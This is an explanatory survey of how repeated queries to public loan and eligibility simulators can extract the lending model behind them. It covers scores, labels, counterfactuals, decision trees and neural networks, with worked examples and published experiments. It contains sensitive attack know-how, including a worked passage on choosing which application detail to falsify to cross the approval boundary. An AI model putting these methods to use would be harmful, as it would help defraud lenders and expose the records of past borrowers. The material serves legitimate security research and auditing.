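# Model extraction through public decision APIs: how repeated queries to a loan or eligibility simulator reveal its decision boundary and its training data

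## How a public loan simulator exposes the model behind it

A loan simulator is an online tool that takes a few of a person's financial details and immediately shows whether a lender would be likely to approve a loan, or at what price. Banks, comparison sites and credit bureaus offer these tools to the public, and some firms offer the same service to other companies' software. A "decision API" is any interface, whether a web form or a programmatic one, that takes a person's details and returns a model's decision, score or price. A query is one set of inputs and the answer returned for it.

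An applicant can query a loan simulator once to decide whether to apply. Someone who sends many queries, changing the details systematically, can learn how the answer depends on each detail and, with enough answers, build a working copy of the model. Researchers call this model extraction and the copy a surrogate. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) surveys more than 100 papers on such attacks and the defences against them, the earliest from 2005 and most from after 2016. Extraction matters to the lender, who paid for the model, and can also matter to the past borrowers whose records it was trained on.

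### From past borrowers to a cut-off

*Scoring and Modeling*, a March 2007 chapter of the examiners' manual from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, describes the usual way to build a lending model. The modeller collects past cases, normally at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 refused applications. In ordinary lending, "bad" tends to mean that the customer fell 90 days or more behind or that the bank wrote off the debt. Nobody knows how the refused applicants would have repaid, so the modeller has to make assumptions.

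Statistical analysis reduces a list of what may be hundreds of characteristics to the few that best predict repayment. Common choices are past credit performance, current debt, and time at the current address and with the current employer. Each possible answer earns points, and the points add up to a score. The bank lends to applicants who score at or above a cut-off and refuses the rest, although some banks have people decide cases near the cut-off. A bank that wants to grow can lower the cut-off and accept more losses without changing the model.

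Logistic regression is a common mathematical form for such a model. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A fictional lender with three inputs will serve as the running example. Income and debt are in thousands of euros, and "years" means years in the current job:

z = 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt + 0.20 × years − 1.5

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

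The probability is the model's estimate of how likely the loan is to turn out well, and the lender approves at 0.5 or above. A real lender would almost certainly set a higher threshold, but 0.5 keeps the arithmetic simple. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and three years in the job has z = 2.0 − 1.0 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 0.1, which gives a probability of 0.525, so the lender approves the loan. With an income of 36, the same applicant has z = −0.1 and a probability of 0.475, so the lender refuses.

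The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer switches. For this lender the switch comes where z equals zero, which rearranges to:

income = 30 + 2 × debt − 4 × years

Every extra thousand euros of debt therefore raises the required income by two thousand, and every extra year in the job lowers it by four thousand. Plotted against the three inputs, this boundary is a flat plane. A decision tree applies a sequence of tests, such as whether income is above 35, which divide the inputs into boxes, and its boundary runs along the sides of those boxes.

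Someone who has never seen the formula can still find the boundary by changing the income until the answer switches. With debt at 10 and three years in the job, it switches at an income of 38. With debt at 11, it switches at 40, so each extra unit of debt requires two more units of income. If the simulator also displays the probability p, the prober does not need to search, because the logarithm of p / (1 − p) is z. With debt back at 10, z is 0.1 at an income of 40 and 0.6 at an income of 50. Ten thousand euros of income therefore add 0.5 to z, so the weight on income is 0.05 per thousand euros. The number of queries needed to recover the whole model depends on the number of inputs and the type of answer the simulator gives.

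### What the interfaces return and what they accept

An interface gives label-only access if it returns only the decision, and score access if it also returns a number, such as a probability, a credit score or an interest rate. British rules push banks towards score access. The Financial Conduct Authority's *BCOBS 8.3 Eligibility tool* (2019) requires a bank with 70,000 or more personal current accounts under one brand to publish a tool that estimates the probability that it would grant a given overdraft. The bank may present the estimate as a percentage, as a dial or in words, and a prober learns much more from a percentage than from the word "likely".

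Prices can reveal similar information, since lenders use scores to set them. A British legal text, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Tool offering indicative price quotes and eligibility indicator* (2017), requires certain providers to give small firms both an indicative price and an indication of eligibility, for borrowing up to £25,000. The comparison site MoneySuperMarket says in *How do the credit card and loan eligibility calculators work* that its users see an eligibility score, and that a score of 100% guarantees them the product at the rate shown.

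Some interfaces also explain their answers. Two widely used methods are SHAP, which gives each input a positive or negative number for its influence on the result, and LIME, which also reports the range that the person's own value falls in. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUTPURSE*, a study of extraction from tabular models, that SHAP's numbers show how much an input matters but not where along its scale the decision changes. A counterfactual explanation does show this, by naming a nearby input that would have received the other decision. European law may make such explanations more common. In a February 2025 ruling on automated credit assessment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. The court added that handing over the algorithm would not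 be an intelligible explanation.

The refused applicant from the example (income 36, debt 10, three years in the job) could receive any of these answers:

| Type of answer | What the applicant sees | What it tells a prober |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | "Refused" | This input lies on the refusal side of the boundary |
| Score | "47.5%" | z is −0.1, so the boundary is close |
| Reason | "Your debt counted against you" | Debt matters, by an unknown amount |
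| Counterfactual | "With 2,000 euros more income you would be approved" | The point (38, 10, 3) lies on the boundary |

A tool's inputs matter as much as its outputs, and many tools accept whatever the user types. Barclays' *Overdraft eligibility* page tells visitors that the likelihood depends only on what they enter, and Starling's *Check your overdraft eligibility* runs no credit check and does not store the details. The FCA does not require banks to verify the inputs, but it does require them to let users try several overdraft amounts in one sitting without re-entering everything. This helps people compare offers, but it also makes it easier to probe the model with repeated queries.

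A prober can also learn from leaving fields blank. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found that several of the commercial model-hosting services they examined answered queries with some inputs missing. If the fictional lender's simulator treated blanks as zero, an empty form would return 18.2%, from which the prober could calculate the constant −1.5. Probing is harder when a service transforms the inputs before the model receives them, for example by sorting incomes into bands. Tramèr and colleagues call queries to such a service indirect. The prober then sees no change while the income stays within one band, and has to find out where the bands begin and end.

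Other tools require a real identity. MoneySuperMarket asks for name, address history and date of birth. According to its *Soft search* page, Sainsbury's Bank needs these details to find the person's credit profile, and customers can run as many soft searches (credit checks that other lenders cannot see) as they like. A prober can therefore send many queries about one person, but can change only the typed inputs, such as income or loan amount, and not the payment history in the credit file. The prober needs another person's details to see how the model treats a different history.

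### Which model produces the answer

A simulator can run the same calculation that the lender uses for real applications, a simplified version of it, or a few fixed rules, and a prober can extract only what the simulator runs. Two British mortgage lenders describe their calculators as the first kind. Virgin Money says its *Affordability calculator* is "fully aligned to our application system". Skipton requires brokers to use its *Affordability Calculator* before every preliminary application, and uses the same tool for its initial underwriting. By contrast, TSB's *Mortgage affordability calculator* gives a broad indication for guidance only.

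Public simulators are often deliberately simplified. The FCA tells banks to take their real approval process into account when they design an overdraft tool, but not to duplicate it, and to ask only for information that customers can readily supply. The German credit bureau SCHUFA reduces its public simulator to seven questions and a rough rating. A surrogate model may therefore copy such a tool perfectly and still predict the lender's decisions poorly.

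Fixed rules are even simpler. Santander's *How much could I borrow for a mortgage?* gives a rough guide that lenders offer about 4.5 times salary. If a calculator only applied this multiple, a single query would be enough to find it. Querying the calculator would reveal nothing about past borrowers, because none of their records were used to build it.

The privacy risk therefore depends less on whether a calculator is real or simplified than on whether its answers come from a model trained on people's records. Only such a model can leak information about its training data. Skipton's calculator deducts tax and National Insurance and counts only half of certain incomes, steps that look like policy rules rather than weights learned from loan histories. A broker could use a faithful copy to work out exactly how much Skipton might lend, yet the copy might contain no information about earlier customers.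 Even a production calculator does not expose the whole decision, since Skipton can still decline an application after the credit check and the review of bank statements.

### Why people probe

The most obvious motive for extracting a model is to get it without paying for it. Tramèr and colleagues considered a customer who is charged per prediction and would rather extract the model once and then use it for free. In lending, a competitor is more likely to benefit, since it would get a scoring rule without first making thousands of loans to find out who repays. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) call this motive theft in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, and distinguish it from reconnaissance, in which the copy is used to mount a further attack.

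One further purpose is to get a bad application approved. Lenders and credit bureaus take this possibility seriously. *Score-Simulator* (Basic Thinking, 2022) reported that SCHUFA's official reason for keeping its formula secret was to prevent manipulation. The bureau has since introduced a points-based score that consumers can add up themselves. Knowing the boundary is less useful when the lender checks the facts afterwards. Virgin Money warns that debts left out of its calculator will show up through the credit reference agency when the customer applies, and Skipton requires documents for every figure. A fraudster could learn from the fictional lender's boundary that one more year in the job counts as much as 4,000 euros of income, but how useful this is depends on whether the lender ever telephones the employer.

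Other probers want to learn about the people whose records trained the model. Membership inference determines whether a given person's record was in the training data. If the model was trained only on defaulted loans, this would reveal the damaging fact that the person had defaulted. Attribute inference uses the model and a person's known details to guess an unknown one, such as income. Property inference estimates a characteristic of the training data as a whole, such as the share of women in it. A surrogate can help with all three, because its owner can examine it as often as necessary without sending the lender another query.

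A regulator, journalist or researcher may also probe a lender to test for discrimination. From outside, this can look identical to model extraction, since both can involve submitting many artificial applicants who differ in only one respect. But the tester needs to know only whether the model treats groups differently, and doesn't need a copy of it. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) uses this difference to propose queries that measure bias while restricting what else the answers reveal. It proves that recovering the model from these queries is computationally hard under standard assumptions. The protection depends on the auditor keeping to those queries, so an ordinary simulator that answers any query does not provide it.

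### When a copy counts as good

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same answer as the original model. It differs from accuracy, which compares a model's answers with what borrowers did. If the lender's model wrongly refuses a group of reliable payers, a surrogate with high fidelity refuses them too, but an accurate one would not. Oliynyk and colleagues list other names for fidelity, including agreement, similarity and, confusingly, extraction accuracy.

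The definition must also specify which inputs to count. One choice is realistic inputs, meaning records of real people that the lender did not use for training and the prober did not use as queries. Magara and colleagues measure fidelity this way. Another is to draw the value of each field uniformly at random from its full permitted range. This uniform measure estimates agreement over all possible forms, including those no real applicant would submit.

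Suppose someone probing the fictional lender always enters five years in the job. Their searches will produce the rule "approve if income is at least 10 + 2 × debt", which is exactly right for people with that tenure. For people with four or six years, the surrogate errs only within a band of incomes 4,000 euros wide. If most applicants have been in their jobs for about five years, fidelity on realistic inputs will be high. At 35 years, the band is 120,000 euros wide. With a debt of 60,000 euros, the lender would accept an income of 10,000, but the surrogate would require 130,000. On forms drawn uniformly from incomes up to 200,000 euros, debts up to 100,000 and job tenures up to 40 years, the surrogate agrees with the lender only about 75% of the time.

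Real applicants occupy a small part of the space of possible forms, since income, debt and age tend to move together. Jagielski and colleagues say this concentration makes it much easier to match a model on natural data than to match it everywhere. Even so, a copy sometimes agrees with the original less often on realistic inputs than on inputs drawn uniformly at random. Tramèr and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement when they extracted public decision trees from the service BigML. In one attack on a tree about steak preferences, the copy agreed with the original on 92.45% of realistic inputs and 86.40% of uniform ones. For a tree that detects spam, the same attack reached 87.20% on realistic inputs and 100% on uniform ones. Real emails probably cluster in a few small regions that random draws almost never hit, and the copy's errors were in those regions.

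A competitor who wants to reproduce a lender's decisions for the lender's actual market needs a copy with high fidelity on realistic inputs. An applicant looking for an odd combination of answers that the model wrongly approves may care more about fidelity on inputs that real customers never enter.

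## How many queries theory says a decision boundary takes

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) set out a framework for learning a rule by asking questions, and it still applies to copying a lending model. A learner tries to identify an unknown set by questioning a teacher who knows it. In a membership query, the learner names one item and the teacher says whether it belongs to the set. In the paper's poker example, the set contains every pair of hands in which the first beats the second. The learner shows the teacher two hands at a time and works out the ranking from the replies. Membership queries are unrelated to membership inference.

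A loan simulator with label-only access answers membership queries, because each completed form tests whether one application is in the unknown set of applications the lender would approve. Tramèr and colleagues therefore treat extraction from decisions alone as a problem learning theorists had already studied. Angluin imagined an expert teacher who is willing to help, whereas a lender would rather not teach its rule to strangers. The lender still has good reason to answer correctly, because a simulator that misled probers would also mislead customers.

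Angluin's learner can also ask equivalence queries, in which the learner proposes a complete rule and the teacher either confirms it or supplies an item that the rule gets wrong. Lenders don't answer such queries, but Angluin proved that random checks can replace them. If a surrogate's fidelity is below 99%, the chance that it matches the lender on all of 299 randomly drawn applicants is less than 5%. A prober who sees 299 matches can therefore be fairly confident in the surrogate, at least for the population the applicants came from. For a simple model, this check takes many more queries than the extraction.

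### When the answer is a score

Logistic regression is the easiest case, because the displayed probability p reveals the weighted sum z directly. With d inputs, d weights and a constant b:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The prober chose the x values and can calculate the left-hand side from the displayed probability, so each answer gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, the weights and the constant. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that d + 1 independent queries are necessary and sufficient. With three inputs, independence means that the four points must not all lie in one plane. Four forms that differed only in income, for example, would give no information about the weight on debt.

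The fictional lender has three inputs, so four queries are enough:

| Income | Debt | Years in job | Probability shown | Recovered z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.182 | −1.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.378 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.076 | −2.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.378 | −0.5 |

The empty form gives the constant, −1.5. An income of 20 raises z by 1, so the weight on income is 0.05 per thousand euros. A debt of 10 lowers z by 1, so the weight on debt is −0.10. Five years in the job raise z by 1, so the weight on tenure is 0.20. Because the simulator rounds to three decimals, the calculated weights are off by about half a percent. If it rounded to whole percentages, the weight on debt would be off by about 7%.

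The prober can choose all four queries in advance and send them together, since none depends on an earlier answer. As Tramèr and colleagues point out, the number of queries doesn't depend on the amount of training data. Extracting weights learned from ten million loans takes no more queries than extracting weights learned from ten thousand.

Here d is the number of weights, which can exceed the number of fields on the form. A scorecard with ten questions and five answers to each has 41 unknowns, made up of a starting total and four point differences per question. Recovering them takes only 41 queries if the simulator shows the score.

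The equations for a neural network are not linear. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a small network with 105 inputs, 20 internal units, five possible outcomes and 2,225 unknowns. They had to solve the equations numerically, could not say in advance how many queries they would need, and risked having the solver converge to a wrong solution. The exact count of d + 1 therefore holds for logistic regression and similar models, but not for every API that returns a score.

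### When the answer is only yes or no

If the simulator returns only a decision, the prober can use bisection to search for the point at which the decision switches. Suppose the prober holds debt at 10 and time in the job at five years, and knows that the required income is between 0 and 100. The prober first enters an income of 50, which the simulator approves, so the threshold is no higher than 50. The prober then enters 25, which the simulator refuses, so the threshold is above 25. Each further query tests the middle of the remaining range and halves it. After ten queries the range runs from 29.98 to 30.08, less than 0.1 wide.

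Two more searches reveal the other inputs' effects. With debt at 11, the income threshold rises to 32, so each unit of debt raises it by two. With debt back at 10 and six years in the job, the threshold is 26, so each year lowers it by four. Together, the thresholds give the lender's whole boundary, income = 30 + 2 × debt − 4 × years, after about 30 yes-or-no answers.

The accuracy of this estimate depends on how far apart the test points are. If the prober knows each threshold to within 0.05, the difference between two thresholds can be wrong by up to 0.1. When the two debts differ by only one unit, the exchange rate can therefore be wrong by up to 5%, which would shift the predicted threshold by up to 5,000 euros for an applicant with 50 units more debt. If the second search uses a debt of 40 instead of 11, the threshold moves by 60 and the same error is divided by 30 units, so the estimate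 is 30 times more precise with no extra queries.

Yes-or-no answers do not reveal the scale of the score. Doubling every weight and the constant would leave every decision unchanged but raise the probability for the applicant with income 40, debt 10 and three years in the job from 52.5% to 55%. A prober with label-only access therefore cannot predict how far a new cut-off would move the boundary. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 would increase every required income by about 27,700 euros. The exchange rates between the inputs would stay the same, so one new search of about ten queries would update the copy.

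No choice of questions could do much better than 30 queries. Each membership query returns one bit, so 30 answers can distinguish at most 2³⁰ possibilities, or about a billion. The prober is trying to find three numbers, each to roughly one part in a thousand, which also gives about a billion possible combinations.

In general, a linear model with d inputs takes d searches, and the length of each search grows with the logarithm of the precision required, so the total number of queries is of order d × log(1/error). A model with 20 inputs would need about 200 queries at the precision used here, and only about 280 to make every threshold ten times more precise.

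### An algorithm for any linear model

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) turned this kind of search into a general algorithm. They were thinking of spammers who test messages against a filter, but the method works the same way for a loan form. The prober starts with one refused and one approved application. For the fictional lender, these could be (20, 10, 2) and (50, 5, 6), where the numbers are income, debt and years.

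1. The prober changes the refused application into the approved one, field by field. Reducing the debt to 5 leaves it refused, and raising the income to 50 then gets it approved. Income must therefore have a non-zero weight. This step takes at most d queries.
2. Bisection on income, with the other fields held still, finds the boundary at (32, 5, 2).
3. The prober moves a known distance off the boundary, for instance to an income of 42, and raises the debt by 1, 2, 4 and then 8 until the lender refuses. Bisection between 4 and 8 shows that 5 units of debt cancel out 10 units of income.
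4. The prober repeats the third step for each remaining field, trying both directions. If even a very large change has no effect, the algorithm treats that field's weight as zero.

Lowd and Meek proved that this method recovers the relative weights to any chosen precision. The number of queries per field grows only with the logarithm of the precision and of the ratio between the weights. Their proof assumes that a field can take any value, which a real form may not allow. For example, the lender would refuse an applicant with an income of 42 only if their time in the job fell to minus half a year. The prober can avoid this problem by starting with a refused application at an income of 22, where two and a half extra years in the job win approval.

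Lowd and Meek wanted to find the change that would get a bad message through the filter at the lowest penalty to the sender, rather than to copy the filter. They assumed that each field has its own penalty per unit of change. In a linear model, the best plan is then to change only the field with the highest ratio of weight to penalty. For example, an applicant with an income of 36, a debt of 10 and three years in the job is just short of approval. If claiming an extra year in the job seems no riskier than claiming an extra 3,000 euros of income, the applicant would do better to lie about the job, because the lender values a year at 4,000 euros of income. To make this choice, the applicant needs only the relative weights, which label-only access reveals.

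### Past decisions and counterfactuals

A broker may have only a file of past decisions and no way to choose queries. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) works out how much such a file reveals if the lender's model is linear. Any applicant who is a weighted average of approved applicants must also be approved. Refusals extend the set of applicants known to be approved. Suppose the lender refused (30, 10, 3) and approved (35, 5, 4). Taking the same step again leads to (40, 0, 5), which the lender must also approve, because a straight path crosses a linear boundary at most once. A standard optimisation program can test whether the file determines the decision for a given applicant, without querying the lender.

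Otto and colleagues also proved how many queries a prober needs if the API returns counterfactual explanations, which depends on how the API measures the "nearest" approved application. If it uses straight-line distance, one counterfactual is enough. The shortest route to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the direction of the change gives the relative weights and the end point gives the boundary's position. For a refused applicant at (20, 20, 2), the fictional lender's nearest approved point is (22, 16, 10). The changes are +2, −4 and +8, so the weights are in the ratio 1 to −2 to 4. Substituting the end point into income − 2 × debt + 4 × years gives 30, the minimum for approval.

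An API that minimises the total size of the changes reveals less. It would advise the same applicant to spend another 10.5 years in the job and change nothing else. The prober learns one point on the boundary and that tenure has the largest weight per unit, but doesn't learn the weights on income and debt. In this case, d + 1 counterfactuals are sufficient. Advice that names only one change is also easier for customers to follow.

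Some APIs offer robust counterfactuals, which lie slightly inside the approval region so that a small change in circumstances does not invalidate the advice. Otto and colleagues showed that the prober must then pair each counterfactual with an ordinary decision. This roughly doubles the work but does not prevent extraction, at least if the prober knows the size of the safety margin.

| What the API returns | Queries for a linear model with d inputs | 3 inputs | 20 inputs |
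|---|---|---|---|
| Score | d + 1 | 4 | 21 |
| Decision only, ten queries per search | about 10 × d | 30 | 200 |
| Counterfactual, straight-line distance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual, smallest total change | d + 1 | 4 | 21 |
| Robust counterfactual, straight-line distance | 1, plus 1 decision | 2 | 2 |
| Robust counterfactual, smallest total change | d + 1, plus d + 1 decisions | 8 | 42 |

These results assume that the counterfactuals are exactly optimal and that every input can take any value. Real software often finds a good counterfactual instead of the best one, and some changes, such as becoming younger, are impossible. Otto and colleagues leave both complications to future work, so the single-query result shows how much an ideal explanation would reveal but does not predict how many queries it would take to extract a real lender's model.

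### What makes a model hard to extract

All these counts depend on the boundary being one flat surface. A model can be much harder to copy if it treats a few isolated cases differently. If a form has 20 yes-or-no questions and the lender approves exactly one combination of answers, each refusal rules out only the combination submitted. Angluin proved that a learner needs 2²⁰ − 1 queries in the worst case, just over a million.

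Isolated cases make it much harder to recover the exact model than to build a useful copy. A surrogate that refused everyone would agree with this lender on all but one of the million possible forms. Angluin made the similar point that if the learner only has to be approximately right, the number of random examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of questions on the form, instead of doubling with each one. Isolated cases therefore hinder an applicant looking for a wrongly approved combination much more than they hinder a competitor.

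A lender may also have several separate routes to approval, such as "homeowner and employed" or "guarantor and no debts". If ticking a box never hurts an applicant, the prober can start from an approved application and untick one box at a time, leaving it unticked if the application is still approved. The boxes that remain make up one route, and finding them takes at most one query per box. Finding an approved application that uses a different route is harder. Angluin showed that without such examples the number of queries can again grow exponentially. A real customer who was approved without fitting any known route could provide one.

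Models with many thresholds cause a related problem. Suppose the fictional lender also refused everyone with an income between 52,000 and 53,000 euros. The search described earlier starts at 50,000 and moves down, so it never tests an income in that band. To be sure of finding any band 1,000 euros wide, the prober would need about 100 evenly spaced queries instead of ten, and about 10,000 to cover two fields together. Decision trees can contain many such bands. The linear equations don't work for trees even with score access, because everyone in the same box gets the same score. But the score can serve as a label for the box, so Tramèr and colleagues change one field at a time and watch for a different score to find each box's edges.

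Yes-or-no fields are hard to probe even in a linear model, because the prober cannot adjust a tick box gradually, and a box with a small weight affects the decision only when the other answers almost balance. Lowd and Meek proved that if every field is a tick box, deciding whether a given one ever matters is NP-complete, meaning that no known method stays fast as the number of fields grows. A scorecard that sorts every answer into bands has this structure. However, if the form also has a field such as income that the model uses without banding, the prober can find the income threshold with the box ticked and again with it unticked, and the difference is the box's weight, measured in income.

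The lender may also transform the inputs in ways the prober doesn't know. Suppose it approves applicants whose debt divided by income is at most 0.3 + 0.02 × years in the job. With a debt of 10, the required income is 33.3 for someone new in the job and 25 after five years. A prober who assumed a straight line would predict 16.7 after ten years, but the true figure is 20. The searches still find correct points on the boundary, and the error comes from connecting them with the wrong formula. A prober who guesses that the lender uses a ratio can correct this with few extra queries.

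### Recovering a neural network exactly

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron calculates a weighted sum, and in the common ReLU design it outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The decision boundary of such a network consists of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches between zero and positive output. An attacker can use these bends to recover the network's weights from its decisions alone.

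*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack that could, in theory, extract a ReLU network from its decisions alone. Its computing time grew exponentially with the number of neurons, and the networks in its experiments had at most four neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) presented a much faster method. The prober finds one point on the boundary and follows the surface until it bends. Several bends caused by the same neuron determine its weights, but the prober needs a further test to learn which side of the bend switches the neuron on. Once the prober knows the first layer, the same procedure works on each later layer in turn. Carlini and colleagues used the method on an image classifier with 832 neurons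 and 935,370 parameters, and argued that both the number of queries and the computing time grow polynomially, meaning as a fixed power of the network's size.

*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) qualifies that conclusion by pointing out that some neurons in trained networks are almost always on. These neurons rarely bend the boundary, and the number of queries needed to see one switch off can grow exponentially with the network's depth. The paper also describes a workaround that infers such a neuron's effect from bends caused by the next layer. The resulting copy can be wrong only on the very rare inputs that would have switched the neuron off.

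The experiments were also incomplete, because the 2024 test on the large classifier read some of the network's internal values directly, which a real prober would have had to infer from queries. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) carried out the first complete extraction of trained deep networks from decisions alone. Their networks classified 784-pixel images and had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of test inputs, but these inputs were random noise, so the figures do not show how well the copies would do on realistic data.

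The extraction took about 5.3 billion queries for four hidden layers and 106 billion for six. At one query per second, the smaller number would take about 170 years. Nearly all the queries were used to find bends, and the method runs a separate search for every input at each bend, so a lending model with 20 inputs should need fewer. If the number of queries is proportional to the number of inputs, that model would still need more than 100 million, or about four years at the same rate. A competitor has little reason to run that many queries, since a surrogate that only approximates the original takes far fewer.

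The attack also relies on conditions that a loan form is unlikely to meet. Ito and colleagues assume that the prober can enter any number, that the network calculates with high precision, and that every neuron connects to all those in the next layer. A form that accepts only whole euros within a fixed range would not allow the tiny changes the method uses to measure how the boundary tilts.

They also assume that the prober already knows the number of layers and neurons. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, removed this assumption. Their attack tries different sizes for a layer, starting from one neuron, and checks whether the recovered weights fit. If the size is too large, the weights recovered for the next layer end in zeros, one for each surplus neuron. But this attack needs the network's raw numerical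 outputs, which a label-only API does not return.

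## Experiments that copy a decision model from its scores and its yes-or-no answers

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues tested model extraction on two commercial services, Amazon and BigML, and later studies still compare their own attacks with these. Both services trained models on data that customers uploaded and then answered queries over the internet. The researchers trained the target models in their own accounts and copied them through the public interface, so they did not attack a lender or any other customer. They ran further tests on their own computers, using public datasets and eight decision trees that BigML users had published.

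### Logistic models and neural networks that return scores

In theory, d + 1 queries are enough to copy a logistic regression model with d inputs and two possible outcomes, and the experiments confirmed this. On six datasets, the copies gave the same answers as the originals on every test input, and their probabilities differed from the originals' by less than a billionth on average. The attacks took 41 queries on average, ranging from three for models with two inputs to 113 for a model with 112. At the time, Google charged at least 50 cents per 1,000 queries for a similar service, so copying even the largest of these models there could have cost less than ten cents.

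Amazon's service took more work because it transformed the inputs first. By default, it divided each numeric field into bands that held equal numbers of training records and gave each band its own weight. Tramèr and colleagues found the edges of the bands by varying one field at a time and watching for jumps in the probability. The weights were then easy to find. Amazon treated blank fields as zeros, so a form with only one field filled in isolated a single weight.

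The researchers tested this on the Adult dataset, a collection of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The extraction took 1,485 queries and two and a half minutes, and cost $0.15. The copy matched the original on every tested input. Amazon's documentation left out some details of the transformations, so the researchers guessed them, attempted an extraction and checked whether the copy worked.

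Neural networks took more queries to copy. For the network with 2,225 unknowns described above, 1,112 queries already gave a copy with 98.2% fidelity on realistic inputs and 94.3% on uniform ones. Ten times as many queries raised both figures above 99.9%. Across all the datasets with more than two outcomes, copying networks of this design with more than 99.9% fidelity took 5,410 queries on average.

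### Finding every leaf of a decision tree

For decision trees, Tramèr and colleagues used the score as a name for each box, or leaf, as outlined earlier. Suppose the fictional lender replaces its formula with this small tree and still approves at 50% or above:

| Income | Further test | Score shown | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 or less | Debt of 5 or less | 58% | Approve |
| 35 or less | Debt above 5 | 31% | Refuse |
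| Above 35 | One year or less in the job | 44% | Refuse |
| Above 35 | More than one year in the job | 81% | Approve |

A prober who has never seen the table can reconstruct it as follows.

1. The prober enters an income of 40, a debt of 10 and three years in the job. The simulator shows 81%.
2. Leaving debt and years alone, the prober tries the lowest and highest incomes the form accepts. The score stays at 81% for an income of 100 but drops to 31% for an income of zero. Bisection finds the change at 35.
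3. The prober does the same with the other fields. Changing the debt has no effect. With zero years in the job the score is 44%, and bisection finds the change at one year. The 81% leaf therefore contains everyone with an income above 35 and more than one year in the job.
4. These searches have revealed two new leaves, 31% and 44%, and the prober now explores each of them from a form that falls inside it. In the 31% leaf, reducing the debt to zero produces a score of 58%, which is a fourth leaf.
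5. The prober explores the 44% and 58% leaves in the same way, finds no new scores and stops.

If a field, such as type of housing, offers a list of options, the prober tries each one. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the square of the number of leaves.

On BigML's live service, the researchers used this method to copy a tree trained on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan customers. The tree had 26 leaves, and the extraction took 1,722 queries and about 17 minutes. A variant that leaves fields blank needed 1,150 queries. When a BigML tree reaches a test on a missing field, it returns the result stored at that point, so an empty form returns the result stored at the first test. In the example, filling in only the debt or the years would not change the result, but filling in the income would, so the prober would know that the tree tests income first. The prober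 can then find the later tests in the same way.

Larger trees took many more queries. The largest of the eight public trees had 318 leaves and took 101,057 queries with the basic method and 29,609 with the variant that uses blanks. Both methods copied a tree perfectly whenever every leaf had its own score. The tree about steak preferences had 193 leaves but only 28 different combinations of answer and score, which explains the errors in the basic method's copy. The variant with blanks still copied this tree perfectly.

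When two leaves share a score, the prober sees no change in moving between them and makes errors. Label-only access makes this much worse, because all approvals look alike and so do all refusals. Suppose the fictional lender showed only its decision. From a refused form with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and one year in the job, lowering the income or the debt would produce another refusal, so the prober would conclude that the lender refuses everyone with a year or less in the job. From an approved form with an income of 35, a debt of 5 and three years in the job, the same method would suggest that the lender approves everyone with a debt of 5 or less. These conclusions contradict each other for new employees with little debt, whose real result depends on their income.

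Tramèr and colleagues did not test extracting decision trees from labels alone. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) argued that existing learning algorithms can in principle extract trees without knowing the path an input takes. *TrEEStealer* (2026), a paper mainly about hardware attacks, tested this in practice by running the 2016 method on ten new BigML trees, using only their plain answers. On the eight trees that predicted a category, the best copies matched between 54% and 95% of answers. The worst result was for a tree that predicted diabetes, which had only two possible answers, so a coin toss would have matched about half.

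The other two trees predicted a number, so most leaves return a unique value that identifies them. The method copied one of these trees perfectly in 28,088 queries, but on the larger one it generated so many queries that it exceeded the one-hour limit. A simulator that quotes an interest rate from a tree would resemble these two, so hiding the approval probability would not protect it. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, call access to a leaf identifier a strong assumption. It is reasonable for a simulator that returns a detailed score or price, but one that returns only a decision does not satisfy it.

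### Copying other models from decisions alone

For other types of model, Tramèr and colleagues tested three ways of training a copy on the target's decisions. The simplest, uniform sampling, sends random forms and trains the copy on the answers. Line-search retraining uses bisection to find forms close to the target's decision boundary and trains the copy on those. Adaptive retraining trains a rough copy on the answers to some random forms, then sends the forms which that copy classifies with the least confidence, trains it again and repeats. If the rough copy placed the fictional lender's income threshold between 25 and 37, the next round would include incomes in that range.

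Adaptive retraining worked best on linear models. It needed 827 queries on average to match the target model on more than 99% of tested inputs, about 20 times as many as the equation-solving attack needed when it had access to scores. Lowd and Meek's method took about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most. Their method was the most efficient when there were enough queries to search along every field, but adaptive retraining did better with few queries because it produces a usable copy after every round.

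Lowd and Meek's searches fail when a service converts a category, such as type of housing, into a set of yes-or-no inputs. For the linear models in the experiments, this conversion made no major difference to adaptive retraining.

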